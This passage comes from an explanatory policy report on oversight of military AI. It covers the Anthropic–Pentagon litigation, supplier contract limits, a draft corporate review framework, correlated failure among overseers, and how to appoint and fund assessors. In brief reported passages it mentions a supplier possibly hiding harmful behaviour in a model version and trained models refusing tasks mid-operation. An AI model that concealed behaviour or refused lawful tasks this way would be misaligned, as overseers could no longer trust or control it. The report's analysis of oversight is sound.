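Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In court the government dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such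 a change.

She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that it had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had not explained to Congress, as the law requires, which milder measures he had considered.

One procedural fault especially relevant to a role map is that the wrong official assessed the risk from Anthropic. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess supplier risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the company's contract. He said reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the task because it had the expertise, but nobody had changed the regulation. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

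Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government had conceded that no statute supported the order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier's model over Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington handled the other designation and refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his authority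 under the statute and the Constitution. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

The courts may have differed partly because the statutes are worded differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which the wording cannot explain.

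Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The California record shows that Anthropic cannot shut down a delivered model, so this worry makes more sense if it is about trained refusals, since a model can decline a task without anyone shutting it down. Tests before delivery reduce that risk, but they can't cover every request made during a war.

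Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the Clearinghouse's summary, she argues that Anthropic "did fall within" the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The summary almost certainly omits a "not", because the sentence as printed would support the majority.

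On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems. The Pentagon had already moved most of the work to other models by September.

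### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The Pentagon's case rests first on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can forbid a particular use of them, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The principle behind their two limits, however humane those limits may sound, would also let another company refuse to help defend an ally whose government it disliked.

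"Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have no agreed boundaries, so someone must settle the hard cases, perhaps within minutes. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Not buying from Anthropic might not have removed this uncertainty, because other contractors could still have built Claude into the systems they sold to the Pentagon.

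Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company argues that declining to sell something is different from sabotaging it. A supplier often knows better than anyone what its product can't do. If the state tries to ruin a company for stating these limits openly, the next company will keep quiet and soldiers may discover them in combat. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about such risks.

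The law is also a weak limit when the customer writes some of the rules, as the Pentagon does with its directive on autonomous weapons. If a company agrees to "any lawful use", that term may cover more uses later than it did when the company signed.

These arguments are mostly about different questions. The Pentagon's argument shows that it should be free to reject a supplier's terms and, if necessary, keep the product out of systems that others build for it. It doesn't justify banning Anthropic from every federal agency or ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Its view that Claude isn't ready for autonomous weapons is evidence about a product, which tests could prove wrong, while its view that surveillance law is out of date is a political opinion. The company may act on that opinion by declining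 the work, but it has no special claim to be right.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published excerpts. According to the excerpts, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

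The weapons term in OpenAI's contract is much weaker than Anthropic's limit because it loosens if the Pentagon relaxes its policy on human control. OpenAI argued that its technical controls made up for this. It kept its models in the cloud and off drones, ran its own safety software and assigned staff with clearances to the work. These controls would let OpenAI see how its models were actually used, which Anthropic could not do with its own. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nobody has published what OpenAI's staff can see or whether they have ever stopped anything.

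Google's terms are known mainly from the press. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to allow use of its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to that report, the contract states that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract reportedly denies Google any veto over lawful operations and requires it to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the report is accurate, Google has given up most of its means of enforcing those limits.

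All three companies named roughly the same two dangers but differed over how to decide whether a use is acceptable. Anthropic wanted to settle this in the contract, whereas OpenAI and Google largely left it to law and Pentagon policy, though OpenAI kept more technical control.

### A review body that cannot block

A former Google DeepMind researcher published a more ambitious design in 2026. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is a draft set of company rules for selling AI to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. The researcher wrote it with Google in mind, and expected Google's cloud business to exploit any loophole and the Pentagon to want no terms at all.

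The first of the draft's two standards forbids using the company's AI in any system that selects and engages targets, unless a person exercises appropriate control over each engagement. A named decision-maker must form an independent judgement. A system fails if it produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate, even if a person formally approves each one. This standard goes further than Anthropic's limit and might well rule out Maven, given the pace of American strikes on the first day of the war. It exempts defences that shoot down incoming missiles.

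The second standard forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who are not already under individual investigation. It covers data an agency buys from a broker as well as data it collects itself, so the agency cannot avoid the rule by buying the data.

The framework keeps sensitive work off disconnected networks. For targeting or surveillance, the company must keep a connection that lets it monitor use and suspend the service within 72 hours. Disconnected networks can run only narrow models for jobs such as translation and maintenance, on licences that expire after 12 months. This would restore the oversight tools that Anthropic lacked. But an enemy can jam connections, so the units that most want targeting or surveillance software may be the least able to accept the connection requirement.

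A seven-person review body would check contracts against the two standards, and would normally finish checking sensitive ones within ten working days. It could not stop a contract, but only the chief scientist or the chief executive could override its finding, and whoever did so would have to explain why in writing within 30 days. The table sets out the main protections.

| Part | How it resists capture | Where it could fail |
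|---|---|---|
| Two written standards | Staff can compare a contract with a text that existed before the deal | The body judges "appropriate" control case by case |
| Seven members | Four are AI researchers, one is an expert from another field, and the two from the government business sit out their own team's deals | The chief scientist appoints them and can remove them |
| Advice without a veto | Managers have less reason to reject the body or pack it | They can override every finding |
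| Yearly count of overrides | AI staff see it, and those on an overridden project may ask to leave it | The public and Congress do not see it |
| Neutral auditor | The company and the government must both agree on the choice | Either can reject every candidate |
| 30 days' notice before closure | The company must disclose unresolved findings to its AI staff | The staff cannot prevent the closure |

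The body's one real power is that nobody may remove or change the monitoring software without its approval. This is a good use of its only veto, because without monitoring the company would not know whether a customer was breaking the standards.

The chief scientist appoints the members, receives their findings and may override them, which is too many roles for one person. If six of the seven members still object after an override, or five in a case about targeting, they can take the matter to the company's board, which does not have to act. Without this route, every finding would go no further than the managers it criticises, yet the author admits to having included it partly as something to give away in negotiations.

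Secrecy is the other weak point. A company lawyer attends every discussion so that the findings count as confidential legal advice. The company can then withhold them from people who sue it, or release the ones that help its defence. The author presents this as a reason for companies to adopt the framework, and cites a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. That may well persuade a legal department, but it also lets the company publish flattering findings and withhold the rest.

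When a contract has an "all lawful use" term, the auditor would verify compliance. The company would also require the government to share its legal memoranda on the planned uses. Requiring both sides to agree on the auditor prevents either from choosing a sympathetic one, but the framework doesn't specify who pays or what happens if they can't agree. A government that objected to two contract limits seems unlikely to share its legal advice.

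The framework's main strength is making overrides visible to people who can react. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and some would leave a company that overrode its own reviewers five times in a year. This pressure works only while staff care about the overrides and can find work elsewhere. According to the framework, no major cloud provider had adopted anything comparable when it was published. Its author published it as a starting point after leaving Google, which suggests Google had not adopted it.

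### Revenue, retaliation and rivals

The Pentagon contract was a fairly small financial incentive for Anthropic, at up to $200 million over two years, but the punishment threatened much larger losses. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was seeking an injunction, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A manager at another AI company who is deciding whether to question a military use now has to consider the risk of losing other customers as well as the contract.

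Competition makes the problem worse because the limits each company sets for itself will tend towards the loosest terms that any capable rival accepts. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one company refuses and its rivals don't, it loses the customer and delays the military by only a few months. A law binding every supplier would remove much of this pressure, and the framework's author wants Congress to pass one that would make the framework unnecessary.

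Companies also change their own rules. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and in 2025 it dropped the promise. The framework includes a notice period because this happened so quietly. Companies can gain from appearing strict, too. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity, and a reputation for caution helps attract staff and some customers. This is a reason to have someone outside the company check whether it keeps its limits, even if they are sincere.

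Few companies have strong checks of their own. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores cover testing and risk analysis as well as governance, so they are only indirect evidence of how rare independent internal oversight is. The policies also deal with catastrophic risks from the models and mostly not with how military customers use them. Several AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord. These auditors may improve checks on catastrophic risks, but they will learn little about military use if the company cannot see it.

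## Choosing and combining overseers

The table compares the three kinds of overseer. The entries describe typical cases, and a particular office may do better or worse.

| | State body | International body | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Strong on weapons, weaker on AI models | Whatever its hired or borrowed specialists bring | Best on its own model, weak on how armies fight |
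| Access to secret use | Best, through clearances and the power to compel | What states agree to show, plus wreckage, satellite images and witnesses | Good on its own cloud, almost none on a network it cannot reach |
| Power to stop a system | Strong, but mostly in the hands of officials who want the system | None without the owner's consent | Can cut off a connected service or refuse to supply the next version |
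| Legitimacy | Strong at home if it answers to a legislature, weak with foreigners | Strongest across borders | Weak, because nobody elected its managers |
| Speed | Minutes for a commander, months or years for an auditor or court | Months or years | Immediate where it has a connection |
| Who can punish it | The minister and the head of government | Its largest funders, or a majority of its members | The government that buys from it |

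The company's weakest point is legitimacy. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, argues that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The objection applies equally to a CEO who agrees to everything.

### Dividing the work

Since each kind of overseer lacks something important, a designer has to share out the tasks.

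1. List them. Setting a standard, gathering evidence, assessing, reporting and acting are a start, but some of these need splitting. Testing a model and investigating a strike are both assessments, for instance, and they need different people.
2. For each task, write down which bodies have the necessary evidence, or could get it if a law or contract entitled them to it.
3. Choose the body on that list with the least to gain or lose from the answer. If they all have a large stake, have an insider hand over the evidence and someone else judge it.
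4. Next to each choice, write who could dismiss its head, cut its budget or shut off its evidence. If one name keeps appearing, move some of the work out of that person's reach.

The last step is easy to skip, because each choice can look sensible on its own.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, developed an early version of this reasoning for civilian AI. They studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They rate how critical an audit is by the severity and uncertainty of the risk to outsiders, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking a developer's claims. They argue that a public body, or auditors it appoints, should handle the critical audits. For the rest, efficiency matters more, so private auditors can do the work under public supervision. American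 regulators, for example, take part in every stage of certifying an aircraft, but leave radio devices to private auditors and check only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of advanced AI models. This could require hundreds of staff in a country the size of the United States. Their study describes who audits what but does not measure which arrangements work best. It also covers only civilian uses and assumes that private companies build the AI.

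A targeting system is critical on all of Stein and colleagues' measures, so by their logic a public body should audit it. But here the public body is also the customer. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as the most independent auditors partly because the public can scrutinise them, and a defence ministry working in secret gets little scrutiny. A designer of military oversight therefore has to check what stake each body has, rather than assume that a public body has none.

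Outside assessment of AI companies has grown quickly since 2024. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In September California created a state designation for independent verifiers, though no company has to use one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That month Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord and have until 31 December to do it, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

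Kalkar and colleagues argue that an assessor's finding should apply only to the version and setting the assessor examined. On that view, a commander can learn very little from a company auditor's clean report about whether the same model can rank targets.

American public bodies became easier to control on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* overturned the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees the ruling as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what government does. But a president could now probably dismiss the head of a new AI regulator over an unwelcome finding. The ruling affects an auditor that works for Congress less.

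*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours private auditors under public supervision, partly because this spreads oversight across institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. This is also a good reason to use the arrangement for military AI, provided the private auditors don't all depend on the defence ministry for their next contract.

### Why shared dependence matters more than the number of layers

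The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a programme office manipulates an assessment, and three overseers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing the manipulation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that one government silences all three, perhaps by dismissing their heads or classifying the evidence. The manipulation succeeds in all of those cases, and in 2.7 per cent of the others:

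0.20 + (0.80 × 0.027) = 0.2216

So the chance of failure is about 22 per cent, eight times as high as before. More generally, if *n* overseers each miss a manipulation with probability *m*, and a shared cause disables all of them with probability *s*, the chance that nobody reports it is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ. Adding overseers shrinks only the second term, so the total cannot fall below *s*. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about physical safety barriers. When each barrier is reliable, even an unlikely shared cause of failure can account for most of the remaining risk.

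The next table shows what happens if the designer tries to improve on the 22 per cent.

| Change to the three overseers | Chance that nobody reports the manipulation (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Train each one until it misses only 10 per cent | 20 |
| Add a fourth that the government can also silence | 21 |
| Add a fourth that the government cannot silence | 7 |
| Add a fourth that the government cannot silence but that misses 60 per cent | 13 |

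Better training and an extra insider barely reduce the risk, but adding an outsider cuts it by about two-fifths, even if the outsider misses twice as much as the other overseers. This is the best argument for involving an international body in overseeing military AI. It will often miss things because it lacks access, but it is hard for any one government to shut down.

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in a classic paper, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), that adding backup units one at a time makes a system more reliable at a geometric rate. This holds only if the units fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme case of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent,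 but one time in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

Overseers can fail together even if nobody silences them. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson had separate programmers write software to the same specification, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also had substantial failures in common. Three overseers who used the same AI model to read strike logs could all overlook the same error.

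A long list of participants can also hide their dependence on the same few members. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint tests by an international network of ten national AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed translations and, later, new tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. If only one or two members could have produced the results, a report signed by all ten provides much less assurance than ten separate checks.

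### Who oversees the overseer?

If an assessor needs an overseer because somebody might capture it, the overseer seems to need one for the same reason, and so on without end. In the civilian system that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the chain grows quickly. One body licenses the verifiers and reviews their work. Another certifies individual evaluators, and an independent body accredits the certifier. An arbitration authority settles disputes over access, and a panel of other verifiers re-examines contested findings. Each of these bodies has a sensible job, but many do not exist yet, and the last one in the chain would still have no overseer.

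The usual answer to the question of who oversees the overseers is that they can check one another, so the chain doesn't need an incorruptible body at the top. James Madison made a similar argument for the American constitution in 1788, saying that each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others. In military AI, an opposition party has a motive to find fault with the minister, a rival supplier to show that the current supplier rigged a test, and a foreign government to seek an explanation if its citizens died in a strike. None of them is impartial, but a test office that expects hostile readers has a good reason to get its report right.

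Combining overseers works only if they disagree about the question at hand. A ministry and its supplier argue over price, but both want the system in service soon, so neither is likely to expose a weak test.

Overseers also need enough information to object. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) looked at oversight bodies in six democracies and found that all had privileged access to classified material, but the law generally kept them away from ongoing operations. An opposition legislator on such a body may have a strong incentive to challenge a flawed targeting system but learn of the flaw only after the campaign has ended.

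The reply fails completely if one actor can punish all the overseers, because they share an interest in staying quiet. It can also fail if the overseers are too hostile, because people will discount an accusation from an enemy state even when it is true. An overseer with opposed interests therefore has to give evidence that others can check for themselves.

### What extra layers cost

Each layer of oversight takes time. Caputo describes a "scrutability tax", the delay, expense and defensive paperwork that build up as government adds procedures to make itself accountable. In his example, American regulators took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. An army might replace its targeting model many times in three years, and soldiers may die waiting for a system that works. Slow bodies such as legislatures and international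 inquiries are therefore better suited to setting standards and investigating strikes than to approving each update.

Extra layers can also blur responsibility. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. The new guards may introduce a fault that disables everyone, each guard may relax because others are watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still help substantially.

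Bunn is probably right about military AI as well, but the warning about relaxed guards fits the Nimrod safety case, where an independent adviser approved work it had not properly checked. The warning also means that the 30 per cent in the example would not stay fixed as the designer added overseers. One remedy is to give each body a different question and make one named official responsible for the final decision. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose that a verifier's findings should count as evidence, and that a regulator, court or buyer should decide what to do about them.

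The third drawback is the risk of leaks, which independence doesn't reduce. If each body that holds a copy of the strike logs has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among five such bodies is nearly 10 per cent. A designer can limit this risk by giving each body only the information its task requires. For example, the people who set the standard for a targeting system don't need last week's target list.

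Few systems justify all these costs. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and many of them need only a competent tester.

### An AI system that recommends targets

A targeting system does justify several layers of oversight. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book's claim that the programme has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a single day. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each target, a day's targets would occupy more than 100 people for an eight-hour shift. Outsiders can't approve strikes at that rate, so they have to check the system, its records and a selection of its results.

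The table applies the procedure to a system like Maven, under American institutions.

| Task | Who should do it | Why | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard, such as the maximum age of a target record | Congress, with advice from military lawyers and engineers | It does not run strikes | Its own majority |
| Test each new version | The Pentagon's test office, with help from the supplier's engineers | It has clearances and does not build the system | The defence secretary |
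| Watch the system in use | A cleared technical body that reports to Congress | It would have no fielding deadlines to meet | The defence secretary, by withholding logs |
| Suspend it in an emergency | Any commander who uses it | Commanders can act at once, usually against their own interest | The defence secretary, by ordering them to resume |
| Investigate a harmful strike from inside | The inspector general | It can open most files | The defence secretary or the president |
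| Investigate the same strike from outside | An international inquiry | It can use wreckage, images and witnesses | A majority of the states behind it |
| Decide whether the system stays in service | The defence secretary, with written reasons to Congress | The state is legally accountable for its strikes | Congress, by cutting the money |

The supplier gets no assessment task of its own because its contract depends on the result. It should still have to report faults it knows about, since it may be the first to find them.

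Two of these jobs have no clear owner. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do this work and provided no money for it, while requiring the Pentagon to deploy new models within about a month. Monitoring is also patchy. The GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

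The cleared technical body does not exist either. Ryan's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026) called for something like it to check companies' contractual safeguards on classified networks.

The main weakness of this design, shown in the last column, is that the defence secretary could disable four of the seven tasks and also makes the final decision. Adding another office inside the Pentagon would not change that, for the same reason that a fourth insider barely helped in the example. It would help more if the system automatically sent the technical body a copy of its logs as it created them. The secretary could then withhold that evidence only by openly cutting the link, and the body's staff could still report problems if the test office and the inspector general stopped doing so.

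This protection works only if Congress is willing to listen. If the president's party controls both chambers and doesn't want to embarrass him, the technical body may report to people who ignore it. The international inquiry would then be the only investigation outside the party's control, which is a good reason to support it even though it will probably never see the logs.

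## Appointing, paying and giving access to assessors

The technical body proposed for Maven would report to Congress, which would give it formal independence from the defence secretary, the kind that a law or contract grants. Actual independence depends on what assessors do when they find something unwelcome, and practical arrangements, such as who renews their contracts, strongly affect that. A designer has to settle six such arrangements.

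| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The head of the programme under assessment | Someone with no stake in the programme, with the legislature's consent |
| For how long | A yearly contract that the assessed party can renew | One fixed term, longer than the minister's, with no renewal |
| Who can dismiss | The minister, without giving reasons | Nobody in the ministry, and only for misconduct that a court can review |
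| Who sets the budget | The ministry, every year | The legislature, for several years at a time |
| Who assigns the assessor to a case | The supplier or the programme office | A lottery among qualified assessors, run by someone else |
| Who grants clearance and access | The assessed party, request by request | A separate security office, working to a deadline, under a law that entitles the assessor to the evidence |

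Strong answers in five of the rows don't make up for a weak answer in the other. For example, an assessor whom nobody can dismiss will still learn very little without a security clearance.

### Appointment and term

Honest assessors differ in how strict they are, so a programme manager who chooses the assessor can pick a lenient one without having to find a corrupt one. Published qualification requirements make this a little harder, because outsiders can see when an appointee doesn't meet them.

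The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board checks safety at the sites where the Energy Department builds and dismantles nuclear weapons. It has good rules on appointments. The Senate must confirm its five members, and no more than three may belong to one party. None may work for the department or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. But the president nominates all the members and can weaken the board by not nominating anyone.

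A quorum rule makes empty seats more damaging. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorums among the ways Congress could restrain agencies that a president controls, since an agency without enough members could not act. A quorum makes sense for a body that issues regulations, but if a body issues warnings, a president could stop them by leaving seats vacant. Its remaining members should therefore be able to keep publishing.

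Short, renewable terms give an assessor a reason to please whoever decides on the renewal. A single long term removes that reason. The head of the GAO serves one 15-year term, and Britain's equivalent serves one 10-year term. But a poor appointee also stays for the full term, and someone who works beside the same engineers for that long may come to share their outlook. Long terms therefore suit the head of an office better than the staff who assess a particular system, who should move to another system after a few years.

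Serving officers need a further rule, because the service they assess also decides their next posting. A ministry could make a senior testing job an officer's last before retirement, or have a board from outside the service decide the officer's next promotion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. Without such a period, an engineer who joined a test office straight from the supplier might have to assess her own work.

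### Dismissal and the inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump removed inspectors general across the government. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* puts the number at 17 and gives the official reason as "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch.

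After Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term with little explanation, Congress amended the law in 2022 to require a president to give it 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime) before removing one. Trump gave neither when he dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that President Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". The president could have dismissed them lawfully with 30 days' notice, so the law guaranteed them only those 30 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

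Hampton Dellinger had stronger legal protection but still lost his job as head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. By law the president could remove him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A trial judge ordered his permanent reinstatement, but an appeals court let the removal take effect while the case continued, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger* (2025). He gave up the case the next day. An official with a good legal case can therefore still be out of office for months when the work needs doing.

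The Supreme Court weakened this kind of protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute let him remove its members only for cause. The Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses some of that power must answer to him, and that he can hold them to account only if he can remove them. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887.

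The ruling does not settle whether Congress can protect an assessor from removal. The majority found that the commission uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. An office that only tests weapons and reports the results does none of these things, which is an argument for treating it differently. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. In a separate case that day, it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, but a new weapons assessor would have no such history. Lower courts are already working out the consequences. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals court considered in November whether Trump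 could remove members of two little-known boards.

*Slaughter* did not concern inspectors general, who had only the right to notice and reasons. Reyes left open whether even that right is constitutional. The right is still worth having because 30 days' notice gives an assessor time to finish a report. A designer could make those days more useful by requiring the office to send its unfinished findings to the legislature as soon as the notice arrives.

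The safest place for an American assessor is probably Congress. Only Congress can remove the head of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), before the end of a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. So an assessor inside Congress can publish a damning report on a targeting system but can't order the Pentagon to switch it off. Countries with other constitutions may be able to give an assessor both powers.

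### Budgets and fees

Protecting the head of an office does little good if the minister can remove its staff. Hegseth removed about half of the Pentagon's test office with one order. A budget that the legislature sets for several years is harder to cut in retaliation for a report. The office should also send its budget request directly to the legislature, so that members can compare it with what the minister proposes.

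Another option is to give the assessor a fixed share of what the ministry spends on AI, much as the UN's later Iraq inspectors were funded by a share of oil revenue. At half of one per cent, a programme worth $1 billion would bring in $5 million for assessment, so the money would grow with the work. But the assessor would earn more when the ministry bought more, and would lose income if a bad report ended a large programme. The legislature can reduce this problem by pooling the money and fixing the share for several years.

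Private assessors also need a fee that covers the work. If a ministry always takes the lowest bid, it may hire a firm that plans to skip some of the tests.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to hire assessors comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

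Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed the right degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

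But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

All 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms took part. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

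1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. A separate technical agency back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. It arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
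4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with what the visits found.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, probably because a very low reading might have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

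The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a plant's reading and the average. The dirtiest plants improved most, presumably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them and would now learn about their emissions.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

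### When honesty costs the assessor work

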